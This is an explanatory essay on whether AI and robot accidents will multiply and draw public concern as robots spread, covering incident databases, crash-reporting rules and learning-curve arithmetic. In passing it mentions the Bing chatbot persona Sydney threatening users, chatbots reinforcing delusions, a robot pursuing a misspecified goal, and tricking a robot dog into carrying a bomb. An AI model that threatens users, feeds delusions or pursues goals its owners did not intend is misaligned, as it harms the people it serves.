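# Whether AI accidents will become more frequent and more salient as robots spread into everyday life

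## The claim and its terms

A robot is a software-controlled machine that senses its surroundings and physically acts on them. Most robots still work in factories. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) puts the number of industrial robots in use at about 5 million, mostly machines that repeat one task, such as spray-painting cars. But driverless taxis now carry passengers in large cities, and robot vacuum cleaners and mowers work around the house. Manufacturers shipped about 2,500 humanoids (robots shaped roughly like a person) in 2024, and one projection has them shipping about 82,000 in 2026.

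Some people expect AI to cause more accidents once it drives cars, carries parcels and helps in homes. They also expect these accidents to make the public notice the risks of AI, because a broken leg on a pavement is easier to grasp than a research paper. This second expectation matters most to people who worry about AI far more capable than today's. Some of them half hope it comes true, because they think the public underrates the danger and that robot accidents might correct this sooner than argument will.

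### Who has made the claim

An early version of the claim appeared in March 2015 in *Superintelligence 27* (2015), a thread on the forum LessWrong for a reading group on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines that outthink people. One commenter began with the principle of differential technological development, which holds that people should speed up protective technologies and hold back risky ones, since the order in which they arrive affects how dangerous they are. The commenter then proposed an odd application of the principle, which was to advance low-risk fields that the public already associates with dangerous AI, with robotics as the obvious candidate. The commenter argued that visible progress in robotics would make people "more inclined to take AI risk seriously, even though it's probably pretty tangential".

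The commenter called this tactic "Not Technically Lying", meaning that one shows people something true and lets them draw a conclusion it hardly supports. The commenter saw no harm in that here, but worried that wider awareness might attract smaller and less careful AI projects. The commenter also noted that awareness had already risen sharply without robots in early 2015, after an open letter on AI, a donation by Elon Musk and a series of popular blog articles.

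That comment was about progress in robotics, not accidents. A comment on a later LessWrong post is closer to the present claim. The post, *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good actually*, suggests that AI agents resembling people would give the public sounder instincts about the danger. The commenter predicted that the full backlash against AI would come once robots looked human enough, and asked readers to imagine Sydney, the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened users in 2023, as a robot in their own house. The commenter expected the gut reaction to have more effect than any paper researchers could publish. Another reader replied that the opposite might happen, because some people already fall in love with chatbots, and more humanlike machines could deepen the attachment and reduce the worry.

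The forecast of more accidents comes from policy researchers as well as forums. Arnold and Toner (2021), in *AI Accidents*, argued that AI could cause more accidents than the technologies behind earlier famous disasters. They reasoned that space shuttles and nuclear plants were few, whereas AI will be everywhere, and that a system's rarest malfunctions become more likely to occur as the conditions in which it runs become more varied. They sorted the failures into three types: failures of robustness, in which unfamiliar input makes the system malfunction; failures of specification, in which the system pursues something subtly different from what its designers meant; and failures of assurance, in which nobody can adequately monitor or control the system while it runs.

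*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) discusses accidents and attention together, and divides the risks of AI with a body into four groups. Its published version appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS as *Emerging Risks from Embodied AI Require Urgent Policy Action*.

| Group | Risks | An example of theirs |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Deliberate harm; accidental harm | A humanoid sets a full glass of milk on a tilted table |
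| Informational | Privacy violations; misinformation | A robot mistakes one object for another and plans an unsafe action around it |
| Economic | Lost jobs; inequality; concentration of power | The wealthy own fleets of humanoids while others must rent |
| Social | Bias; unclear liability; lack of transparency and trust; unhealthy attachment; upheaval of society at large | A robotic surgeon removes a healthy organ and nobody knows who should pay |

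Accidental harm is thus one risk among twelve. Perlo and colleagues trace it to badly specified goals, robots' poor grasp of what things mean, broken hardware, and the "reality gap", the difference between the simulations where engineers train many robots and the world where those robots work. They say little about attention, only that policymakers may quickly become aware of these risks through headline-grabbing breakthroughs or threats, which could push robots up the political agenda. This prediction is about officials and robots, and does not extend to the public or to AI without a body.

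### The terms

Perlo and colleagues use "embodied AI" for systems that are grounded in the physical world and learn through perception and action, though they concede that the phrase is partly marketing. "Robot" is a plainer and broader word that also covers a factory arm running fixed code. The difference matters for safety. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* explains that engineers could limit the danger of an older arm by mapping its path and putting a cage or a laser tripwire around it. A robot that runs on a foundation model, the kind of internet-trained AI behind chatbots, plans its actions on the spot, so engineers can't map its path beforehand.

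An *AI accident* is unintended harm caused at least partly by the behaviour of an AI system. *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms* (2017) adopts a narrower definition from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), which refers to "unintended and harmful behavior" that may arise from poor design. Requiring poor design is too strict, because a well-designed system can still hurt someone when its owner uses it somewhere its designers didn't anticipate. Both definitions exclude attacks and other deliberate misuse, such as tricking a robot dog into carrying a bomb.

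An *incident* is an event that someone has recorded as harm or near-harm involving an AI system or a robot, whatever the cause. Incidents therefore include many events that are not AI accidents and exclude AI accidents that nobody reports.

"More frequent" needs three terms. *Exposure* is how much a machine is used where it could do harm, in miles, hours or robot-years. The *accident count* is the number of accidents in a period, and the *accident rate* is the count divided by the exposure:

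accident rate = accident count ÷ exposure

Rachman and colleagues illustrate the difference between count and rate using mistakes rather than accidents. A robot that acts as intended 99% of the time has a low error rate, but if it makes 10,000 movements a day, it still makes 100 mistakes a day. Neither the count nor the rate includes accidents involving the drivers or tools that robots replace. The *net effect* includes them because it is the change in all accidents combined.

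*Salience* is how readily an event or a risk comes to mind and how high it ranks among people's concerns. *Attribution* is the judgment of who or what caused an accident, whether the AI, its maker, its operator or the victim. People can get attribution badly wrong. *Robots Are Already Killing People* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2023) describes how a malfunctioning robot killed Kenji Urada at a Kawasaki plant in 1981. It quotes a legal scholar's account in which the robot determined that pushing the worker into another machine was the most efficient way to remove a threat. But a factory arm of 1981 followed programmed motions and had no concept of a threat.

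*Carry-over* is the spread of concern from one AI system's failure to other AI systems or to AI in general. After a humanoid was filmed kicking a child in the chest, Ulanoff (2026), in *I just watched a robot kick a child and I'm over it*, expressed doubts about letting early humanoids into homes at all. Here concern spread from one robot to other robots. It would have to spread further to reach chatbots or future superhuman systems.

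### Four hard cases

Some events are hard to classify under these definitions. For these, it helps to ask whether the harm would still have happened if conventional software or a competent person had done the AI's part.

In a shopping centre in China, a humanoid robot performing a martial-arts routine struck a boy who had crossed the safety line. Hu (2026) reported in *机器人表演伤人，谁该为安全兜底？*, an article for the business news outlet Yicai, that someone at the rental company said the robot could not break off its routine in time once it had received the command. If the moves were fixed in advance, the leg would have swung the same way whatever software the robot ran. That would make it a robot accident, and an incident once somebody records it, but not an AI accident. More AI might even have prevented it, since a robot that reliably spotted children might have stopped.

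In the next case, a human driver runs into the back of a driverless taxi waiting at a red light. The crash may well be recorded, because the US road safety regulator's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021. But *An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms* counts a self-driving crash as an "AI accident" only if the algorithm was at fault, and this driver would have hit any car that was there. The crash would be an AI accident if the taxi had stopped for no good reason. Arnold and Toner imagine a software update that makes a fleet of driverless taxis mistake Bruce Springsteen's face on bus advertisements for a pedestrian. The taxis stop suddenly in traffic, and thousands of collisions follow. In many of them the taxi would presumably be hit from behind, but the AI would still be the cause.

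A robot that a person steers remotely can look just like one that steers itself. According to Perlo and colleagues, EU drone rules distinguish remotely piloted drones, automatic drones that fly a pre-planned route, and autonomous drones that navigate without a pilot's intervention. The same distinction can be applied to ground robots. If the harm results from the pilot's choice, it is not an AI accident. But a remotely piloted robot may rely on trained software to stay upright, and if that software fails through no fault of the pilot, the resulting harm is an AI accident.

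AI accidents can also happen without robots. *Human-looking robots are a bad idea*, another forum post, mentions scandals in which chatbots reinforced delusions or suggested harmful actions, which a competent adviser would not have done. When such responses lead to harm that nobody intended, they are AI accidents. These cases complicate the claim because they give the public a separate reason to worry about AI, so if concern rises as robots spread, robots may not be the cause.

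### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. Robots will spread among people.
2. Their accidents will multiply.
3. People will notice the accidents.
4. People will blame the accidents on AI.
5. The concern will extend to AI risk in general.

Even if each of the argument's five premises is plausible, they may be unlikely to all be true. As an illustration, if each premise had a four-in-five chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about one in three (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

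The first premise looks the safest, though how quickly robots will spread is uncertain. Rachman and colleagues quote Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, who expects robots in daily life within five to ten years. They also call talk of millions or billions of robots wildly speculative. The second premise is about the total number of accidents, so it can be true even if each robot becomes safer.

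The fourth is less certain, because people may place the blame elsewhere. The people Hu interviewed about robot shows mainly held operators and venues responsible. A lawyer among them thought the robot's maker would owe nothing unless someone could prove a defect.

*An intervention to shape policy dialogue, communication, and AI research norms* supports the fifth premise by putting AI accidents on a single scale with no upper limit, from a self-driving crash through a household blunder to a catastrophe with a superintelligent machine. People who accept that the small accidents could happen can then move by believable steps to accepting that the large ones could too. One reader objected that this wins agreement by blurring the subject, since a researcher can want safe self-driving cars without sharing anyone's fears about superintelligence. Schneier and Ottenheimer go further and use robot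 deaths to argue the opposite, asking why anyone should worry about a theoretical all-powerful program when there are more immediate problems. On their view, robot accidents are a reason to attend to robots, and concern about them might compete with concern about advanced AI.

The third premise also does not need the second, although the numbering suggests a chain. Accidents can become more frequent without becoming more salient. Schneier and Ottenheimer report what was reputedly the first killing of a person by a robot, in 1979, and 41 recorded deaths from workplace robots in the United States between 1992 and 2017, which is probably an undercount. Yet in 2023 they could still build a magazine article around the news that robots were already killing people. A near miss can also draw attention and lead people to blame AI without adding to the accident count. At a festival in China, a humanoid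 robot lurched towards a woman in the crowd. AlterNet's *A robot nearly headbutted a festival spectator in China*, by a group of robotics researchers, describes how the footage went viral and set off a fierce debate over whether the machine had attacked or tripped. In ScienceAlert's *Viral footage of robot headbutting woman raises safety questions*, which carries the same researchers' article, they complain that the media had once again blamed AI when AI was not the issue.

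The five premises do not address whether the public would have learned something true. The 2015 commenter thought the link was tangential but did not mind. *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good actually* is more hopeful, and predicts that more evidence will, on the whole, push people towards the truth.

A warning shot is a limited harm that makes many people take a larger danger of the same kind seriously. Whether a robot accident could fairly serve as one depends on why the robot failed. Northeastern University's *Building a better robot (that won't feed you the cat)* describes a lecture in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell showed an invented headline, "Deranged Robot Cooks Kitty for Family Dinner". In his example, the children are hungry, the fridge is empty, and the robot takes account of the cat's nutritional value but not its sentimental value. The robot's goal is not quite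 the one its owners had in mind, and Russell fears the same fault in machines more intelligent than people, so this accident could fairly serve as a warning shot. A robot that dropped a pan on the cat because a motor failed might get a similar headline, but that accident would not be evidence of the danger Russell fears.

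## Accident counts, accident rates and exposure

Whether robots' accidents will multiply, as the second premise has it, is partly a matter of arithmetic. Rearranging the definition of the accident rate gives

accident count = exposure × accident rate

so the count rises whenever exposure grows by a larger factor than the rate falls. If robots work three times as many hours and each hour becomes half as dangerous, accidents go up by half.

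Accidents tend to follow exposure. *Autonomous Vehicles* found a correlation of 0.73 between monthly miles and monthly accidents among the companies that first tested self-driving cars on public roads, though from only twelve accidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compared the automated-vehicle crashes that companies reported under the US Standing General Order in 2024 and 2025. Reports rose 1.9-fold, from 537 to 1,021, while miles grew about 3.3-fold, from roughly 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 reports per million miles.

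The true fall was probably smaller. Waymo (2025), the largest driverless-taxi company in the US, notes in its safety data that on 16 June 2025 the regulator stopped requiring reports of many minor crashes. Under the old rules the count would have risen further. The miles are also estimates, as is common, and this can change the rate a good deal. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts Waymo's rate in four cities at 4.8 reported crashes per million miles if its cars drove 130 million miles, and at 6.3 if they drove 100 million.

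### A learning curve

A forecast of the count needs some assumption about how the rate will change. A common one is that makers learn from use, so that the rate falls by the same percentage each time cumulative exposure doubles. Write E for exposure in the current year, K for all exposure so far, and r₁ for the rate when K was one unit:

r = r₁ × K^(−b)

The exponent b sets the steepness of the curve. Each doubling of K multiplies the rate by 2^(−b), so the rate falls by 20% per doubling when b = 0.32 and by half when b = 1.

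Now suppose exposure grows exponentially at a rate g. Adding up all past exposure gives K = E/g, which means K is a fixed multiple of E. (If exposure doubles every year, for instance, the latest year always makes up half of the total.) K can therefore stand in for E, apart from a constant:

count = E × r ∝ E × E^(−b) = E^(1−b)

The accident count rises if b is below 1, stays flat if b equals 1, and falls if b is above 1. If exposure doubles every year and the accident rate falls 20% per doubling, the count grows by a factor of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, or 60% a year. The count would stay flat only if the rate halved with each doubling.

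| Fall in rate per doubling | b | Yearly change in count if exposure doubles yearly | Count after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.15 | +80% | 357 |
| 20% | 0.32 | +60% | 110 |
| 34% | 0.6 | +32% | 16 |
| 50% | 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 60% | 1.32 | −20% | 0.1 |

Exposure could grow much more. Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles in 2022, according to Waymo, while automated vehicles drove 187 million miles in 2025. Automated mileage would have to double about 14 times to match the 2022 total. If the accident rate fell 20% with each doubling, the yearly number of accidents would then be about 720 times as high as in 2025.

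Annual exposure (E) must eventually stop growing. The accident count then starts to fall, because cumulative exposure (K) keeps rising and the accident rate keeps dropping. The fall is slow because each doubling of K takes longer than the last. When yearly doubling stops, K equals two years of exposure at the new level, so the next three doublings take two, four and eight years. On the 20% curve, where each doubling of K cuts the accident rate by 20%, the count would take about 15 years to drop to half its peak.

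That estimate assumes that robots become safer through use, which accident data from the growth phase can't confirm. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017) tested experience curves on the costs of 51 products and technologies. They show that when cumulative production grows at a steady exponential rate, a curve driven by experience is indistinguishable from one driven by the passage of time. Likewise, while exposure to robots doubles every year, "20% safer per doubling" and "20% safer per year" fit the accident data equally well. Once growth stops, the accident count halves in about three years if safety improves with time, instead of fifteen if it improves with use.

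### How steep the measured curves are

Engineers have measured such curves for decades. In 1964 J. T. Duane noticed that when engineers repeatedly test a machine and fix its faults, the average time between failures plotted against total running time on logarithmic scales forms a straight line with slope b. According to *Duane plots*, a page in the engineering handbook of NIST, the US standards agency, b lies between 0.3 and 0.6 in virtually all such tests, which means the failure rate falls by 19% to 34% each time the running time doubles. The upper end is close to the best achieved. In one example, where b was 0.44, a machine failed eight times in 1,500 hours. The average gap between failures was 187 hours over the whole test but had reached about 333 hours by the end.

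A failure in a test is not an accident among the public, and a test team is actively hunting for faults. Fleets in ordinary use may therefore learn more slowly. They may also stop learning. Jones (2022), in *A Misperception in Reliability Growth Modelling*, gives a similar range of slopes, 0.2 to 0.6, but warns that improvement usually ends once the rate is low enough, leaving rare or uncorrectable faults. Jones therefore adds a constant floor c to the curve:

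average failure rate = a × K^(−b) + c

Once the part of the accident rate that engineers can reduce has become small, doubling the number of robots doubles the number of accidents. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing* explains that the last faults are hard to remove because engineers can't fix a fault until they find it, and rarer faults take longer to appear. For driverless taxis, some of the remaining accidents are caused by other people's driving, such as a drunk driver hitting the taxi, which no update to the taxi will prevent.

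Aircraft accidents are a closer comparison than test failures. Trobaugh (1969), in *The Pure Birth Process Applied to Navy Aircraft Accidents*, modelled non-combat accidents of US Navy aircraft, one aircraft model at a time. In this approach the rate depends on the number of past accidents, n, rather than on hours flown:

rate after n accidents = α + γ × μⁿ

Here γ is the avoidable part of the initial rate, μ is the fraction of that part that remains after each accident, and α is a floor. Trobaugh notes that without a floor, the total number of accidents grows only logarithmically with flying time. This implies a rate that eventually falls in proportion to 1/K, which is the b = 1 case. So makers who learn only from their own accidents, and remove the same share of the remaining risk each time, can at best hold the number of accidents per year flat while exposure grows exponentially. To reduce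 it, they would also have to learn from other sources, such as near misses, simulation or a competitor's accidents.

The data on driverless vehicles are too sparse to estimate the slope, b, with confidence, but they don't suggest that it is above 1. The figures from Mengesha and colleagues imply a b of about 0.46 if yearly miles stand in for cumulative miles, and about 0.6 if cumulative miles are reconstructed from their estimates. The change in reporting rules biases both estimates downward. Injury crashes, which were unaffected by that change, give a b of only about 0.13 in Waymo's record between 127 million and 271 million miles, even though the company was also moving into cities where driving is harder.

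Smaller datasets can't show even whether accidents are increasing or decreasing. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared 39 incidents involving driverless cars with 23.4 million miles driven in California. The count rose and the rate per mile fell, but neither trend was statistically distinguishable from no change.

Older work used disengagements, which occur when a human safety driver takes over from the software or the software hands back control. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) cites evidence that disengagements per mile fell over three years as the vehicles drove more miles, but did not reach the makers' own targets. However, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) cautions that the disengagement rate is not a safety indicator.

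### Rare severe accidents

The smooth curves above show averages over many accidents. Severe accidents may be so rare that a small fleet has none for years, even if each robot is as dangerous then as it will be later.

Suppose a type of robot seriously injures a person once per 10 million robot-hours on average. A fleet of 1,000 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, accumulates 2 million robot-hours and averages 0.2 such accidents a year. If accidents occur independently, the chance of at least one in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%. A fleet of 100,000 robots would average 20 a year, roughly one every 18 days. Even if the accident rate per robot-hour fell to a tenth of its original level, the larger fleet would still average two a year, and the chance of at least one would be 86%.

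The small fleet's clean record is also weak evidence of safety. By a standard statistical rule, zero accidents in T hours shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/T. For 2 million hours, that limit is 15 times the rate in this example. A company could expand from 1,000 robots to 100,000 after a year without accidents and have its first serious injuries within weeks, even if the machines had not changed.

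### When every operator improves and the average gets worse

An overall rate mixes operators and places that may differ widely. In San Francisco, for example, *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that the driverless cars of Cruise, then a competitor of Waymo, crashed more often per mile than Waymo's. If the more dangerous operator gains share, the overall rate can rise although everyone is improving. Take an established company and a newcomer, with invented figures:

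| | Year 1 miles | Year 1 accidents per million miles | Year 2 miles | Year 2 accidents per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established company | 9 million | 2 | 10 million | 1.8 |
| Newcomer | 1 million | 10 | 10 million | 8 |
| Both together | 10 million | 2.8 | 20 million | 4.9 |

The established company's accident rate fell by 10% and the newcomer's by 20%, yet their combined rate rose by 75%, and total accidents rose from 28 to 98. This is called Simpson's paradox. It can also occur within a single company, when its taxis spread from wide suburban roads to a crowded city centre, or when household robots move from tidy test homes to homes with toddlers.

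This complicates the learning curve, because K helps only the people who can learn from it. If ten companies with equal fleets keep their data to themselves, each has a tenth of the experience. With b at 0.32, their accident rate would be about 2.1 times (10^0.32) that of a single company with all the experience. In a young industry with many makers, each maker therefore starts with little experience and a high accident rate.

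### Accidents that robots prevent

We can't tell from any of this whether people are less safe overall. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a full analysis must consider the net effect.

In a hypothetical city, residents drive a billion miles a year and have four injury crashes per million miles, or 4,000 in all. Driverless taxis then take over a tenth of the miles and have one injury crash per million. Robot crashes rise from none to 100 a year, while crashes by human drivers fall from 4,000 to 3,600, so the total falls to 3,700. The second premise is true in this city even though the city has become safer. In a real comparison of this kind, Waymo estimates that its taxis have been in 841 fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have been over the same distance.

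The net effect depends on what the robots replace. In the example, a robot-driven mile is a quarter as dangerous as a human-driven one, so the total number of accidents falls only if the taxis drive fewer than four miles for each human-driven mile they replace. They would exceed that ratio if most of their passengers would otherwise have taken trains or stayed at home. Some robots prevent almost no accidents by replacing people. A humanoid that performs in a shopping centre replaces at most a human performer, who would rarely injure a spectator, so nearly all of its accidents are additional.

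### One fix for the whole fleet, and one fault

The best reason to doubt the second premise is that past learning curves may be a poor guide to machines that share software. Each human driver has to learn to handle black ice, and a carmaker that finds a weak bolt has to recall the cars, but a robot company can correct a software fault once and send the correction to every machine overnight. It can also replay a single near miss thousands of times in simulation, so the company can learn from it without waiting for accidents. Some improvements may also come from general AI research rather than the fleet's own experience. A better vision model could cut the accident rate sharply in a month when K barely changed. If the rate more than halved with each doubling of exposure, accidents would become rarer as robots spread.

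This could happen, but the driverless vehicles on American roads already run on software that their makers can update, and the slopes above are still well below 1. A shared fix also helps only with faults that engineers have identified and can correct, and it does not lower the floor.

Shared software can spread a fault as fast as a repair. Arnold and Toner's imagined update, which makes taxis mistake Bruce Springsteen for a pedestrian, would quickly reach every taxi. Suppose a bad update made serious injuries 100 times as likely in the fleet of 100,000 robots, where 20 are expected in a normal year. If the company needed a week to notice and withdraw the update, about 38 serious injuries would be expected in that week, nearly twice the normal number for a year. The calculation of rare accidents assumed that they happen independently, which isn't true when a shared fault causes them. Human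 drivers seldom all make the same new mistake at the same time, so a fleet with shared software could have a lower average accident rate than any earlier machine but a higher rate in its worst week.

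## Recorded incidents and actual accidents

Published totals count recorded AI incidents, and nobody counts accidents directly. An event is usually recorded because a law requires someone to report it, a journalist writes about it, or an editor looks for it. Reporting laws, press coverage and editors' searches can all change while the machines remain equally dangerous, so a rise in recorded incidents does not necessarily mean more accidents.

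### Reports that the law requires

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) requires some companies to report crashes under its Standing General Order. The order is the only national source of data on self-driving crashes in the US, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the order applies to only 106 named companies. A company must file a report within five days if its system was engaged within 30 seconds of a crash in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or a vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. This rule covers both driverless systems and driver assistance, which requires a person to keep watching the road. For driverless systems, companies must also report crashes in which a vehicle is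 towed away and, once a month, many that only damage property.

Mengesha and colleagues counted 1,021 reports for 2025. NHTSA now expects about 5,425 a year from driverless systems and another 3,704 from driver assistance. These are projections for estimating paperwork, but the regulator is evidently preparing for a steep rise.

Other legal reporting duties cover robots only incidentally. US employers must report every work-related death, amputation, loss of an eye or admission to hospital, whatever caused it. Makers of medical devices, including surgical robots, must report deaths and serious injuries to which a device may have contributed. Neither duty depends on whether the machine used AI, so anyone counting robot incidents has to pick them out of a much larger set of reports.

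The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents, such as deaths and serious damage to health or property, to national authorities. This requirement was originally set to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules it depends on to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Under either schedule, these reports can't provide a full-year total for 2025 or 2026.

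### Records built from the news

Most AI systems are not subject to such a reporting requirement. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* contrasts them with American aviation, where the law requires incident reports, and for that reason calls the database's entries "public incidents". Anyone can submit a news article or official document, and editors decide whether it describes an event in which AI caused or nearly caused harm. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 233 incidents in the database for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The AI Incident Database (2026) added another 109 between February and April 2026, but much of that work went into older events that its editors had missed.

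Robots account for a minority of these incidents. TIME reports that before 2023, autonomous vehicles, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often. Since then, incidents linked to deepfake video have outnumbered all three combined. The rise from 233 to 362 is therefore very weak evidence about robot incidents, which could have fallen over the same period.

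The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated monitor. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor collects news events tagged with concepts such as machine learning, facial recognition or self-driving cars, and that language models then classify them. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor's count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326 a month. The monitor records about as many incidents in a month as the AI Incident Database does in a year. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the coverage into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, which mostly concern software.

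### Registers of robot incidents

The Machine Record is a newer public register that covers only commercial physical robots. Its editors accept a regulator or court document on its own, but require reports from two independent outlets for a case based on news. By early December 2026, its case numbers had reached at least 984.

That figure is not a yearly total, because a new register adds old incidents as well as recent ones. In The Machine Record, case 925, *Employee Ruptures Intestines When Struck By Robotic Arm*, is a factory injury from February 2019, and case 960 is a delivery robot's collision from October 2026. A graph of the register's size over time would rise steeply, but the rise would mostly reflect how much its editors had read. A smaller project, Failure First, expanded its database of robot incidents from 66 entries to 92 in one day by cataloguing events going back to 2000.

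### The rule change of June 2025

The law fixes what companies must report under the Standing General Order, which makes it look more reliable, but since June 2025 the order has excluded many minor crashes. If a driverless car crashes and there is no injury, airbag deployment or towing, the crash is now reportable only if the damage will probably exceed $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if the driverless car struck something. NHTSA meant these limits to filter out cases in which another vehicle hit a stationary car. In its experience, reports of "fender benders" seldom helped it find defects. It also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they have different information.

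It is hard to tell how much these changes lowered the count because mileage was growing quickly at the same time. NHTSA expects the yearly paperwork to fall by 39%, from 31,319 hours to 19,208, but part of that reduction comes from shortening the forms and dropping the requirement for companies to file in months with nothing to report.

As a hypothetical example, suppose the new rule excludes a quarter of the crashes that the old one covered, and that crashes were spread evenly over 2025. The old rule would then have produced about 1,180 reports that year instead of 1,021. Reports would have grown 2.2-fold since 2024 instead of 1.9-fold, and the rate would have been 6.3 per million miles instead of 5.4. In this case the recorded figures would understate growth, whereas people usually suspect incident databases of overstating it.

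### What else moves the line

Records define incidents differently, and the definitions change over time. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. This is similar to the test for an AI accident, but the database also includes deliberate misuse such as deepfake scams. The Standing General Order has no such test, so the federal file includes crashes like the one in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. In that crash, a speeding SUV hit a Waymo standing at a red light, and the SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries.

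The OECD changed its definition of an AI incident in November 2024. The older definition, used in its *Event Registry data*, included mere "deviations from expected performance". The OECD is reclassifying its older entries under the new method. Until it finishes, any trend line that crosses that date combines counts made under two different definitions.

A record's threshold matters just as much. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 68* concerns a security robot that drove itself into a fountain. Failure First objects that such an event can sit in the same database as a pedestrian's death with nothing to mark the difference, and proposes scoring each incident from 0 to 20. Even the federal crash file is full of small events. Waymo calculates that in 41% of its reported collisions, neither vehicle's velocity changed by as much as 1 mph, which usually means dents and scratches. (The figure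 leaves out crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists.)

Human drivers seldom report such contacts. Waymo cites NHTSA estimates that about 60% of property-damage crashes and 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Elsewhere Waymo gives the first figure as 69.7%, possibly a misprint for 59.7%. If 60% is right, a driverless car that crashed as often as a human driver but reported every crash would appear to have 2.5 times as many property-damage crashes. For injury crashes the factor is about 1.5. Waymo therefore scales up the human figures before comparing them with its own. The correction is rough because it uses a national average, and underreporting probably varies from city to city.

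A new legal duty to report accidents can make the recorded number rise even when the actual number does not, because accidents that went unrecorded one year become reportable the next. How many crashes a company reports also depends on how many it learns about. NHTSA warns in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that some carmakers receive data from a vehicle almost immediately after a crash, while others learn of it only if the owner contacts them. Carmakers in the first group may report more crashes just because they have better data. If those in the second group installed the same equipment, their reported crashes would jump even though their cars were no less safe than before.

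Press attention shapes every record that relies on news. Stanford HAI notes that the AI Incident Database leans towards English-language media and conspicuous events. Its editors' interests also affect what it records. In mid-2026 one editor read about manipulated media around an election in Kosovo, began working backwards through the local press, and added a cluster of incidents from that small country. The same batch included a number of autonomous-vehicle incidents, and the AI Incident Database warned readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) points out that editors keep adding incidents to past years, so the total for the latest year is always incomplete.

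Dividing coverage of AI incidents by all AI news coverage is one way to correct for press attention. The OECD observes that incidents seem to be getting more coverage but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share is useful, but it doesn't measure safety, because it would also fall if journalists wrote more about AI companies' stock prices while accidents per robot stayed the same.

Some incidents get no press coverage. In May 2026, a remotely driven test vehicle in Bern touched a parked one while reversing into a space. The details in The Machine Record's *A remotely driven LOXO test vehicle touched a parked vehicle* come from a list that the Swiss roads office released under freedom-of-information law on 30 November, six months later.

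Makers now advertise as AI much software that they would once have called automation, and journalists repeat the word. A wrist broken by a factory arm would have been reported as a machinery accident in 1995 but may be reported as an AI accident today. This affects the OECD monitor most, because it starts by searching for news with AI-related tags. Atherton and McGregor guard against it by telling editors that an incident doesn't qualify just because an organisation calls a program "AI", and that the AI must have helped cause the harm. NHTSA also found labelling errors in the federal file, where companies had sometimes filed driver-assistance systems as driverless ones, and the reverse.

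Duplicates inflate totals when people count documents rather than events. NHTSA expects 9,574 submissions a year, including 445 updates to crashes that companies have already reported. The agency gives reports of the same crash a shared number, but the matching can fail when a vehicle's identification number is missing or wrong. The AI Incident Database attaches later articles and lawsuits to the original incident, but its editors may record a whole campaign of misuse as one incident and a notable event within it as another. Combining records from different sources increases the risk of double counting. For example, The Machine Record includes a September 2026 crash in Los Angeles whose only source is Waymo's report to NHTSA, so adding its records to NHTSA's would count that crash twice.

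The last difficulty is missing exposure data, since NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles drive. Commenters raised the matter in 2026, but the agency declined to add the requirement, saying the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. Outsiders therefore depend on what each company chooses to publish. According to Electrek's *Tesla reports another ‘Robotaxi’ crash, still only has a single unsupervised car* (2026), Tesla reported one new crash of its driverless-taxi service in February 2026, after five the month before. Without the mileage, outsiders cannot tell whether the cars had become safer or had driven less.

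### A test for real growth

A rising accident count is at least fair evidence that accidents of a given severity have become more numerous if the severity threshold and the reporting rule stayed the same throughout the period. The threshold should preferably be an event that is hard to overlook, such as an airbag opening or a hospital admission. Dividing the count by the amount of robot use then separates growth in use from growth in danger.

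| Series | Same severity? | Same reporting rule? | Exposure known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, 2024 to 2025 | No | No, depends on news and editors | No |
| All driverless crash reports to NHTSA, 2024 to 2025 | No | No, changed in June 2025 | Estimates only |
| Tesla's driverless-taxi crashes since mid-2025 | Yes, if sorted by injury | Yes | No |
| Waymo's injury crashes | Yes | Yes | Yes, the company publishes its miles |

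Waymo's record of injury crashes passes this test, which is why so much of the argument about robot safety relies on one company's data. Waymo reports its own miles and crashes, but it lists the federal report numbers so that outsiders can check which crashes it included.

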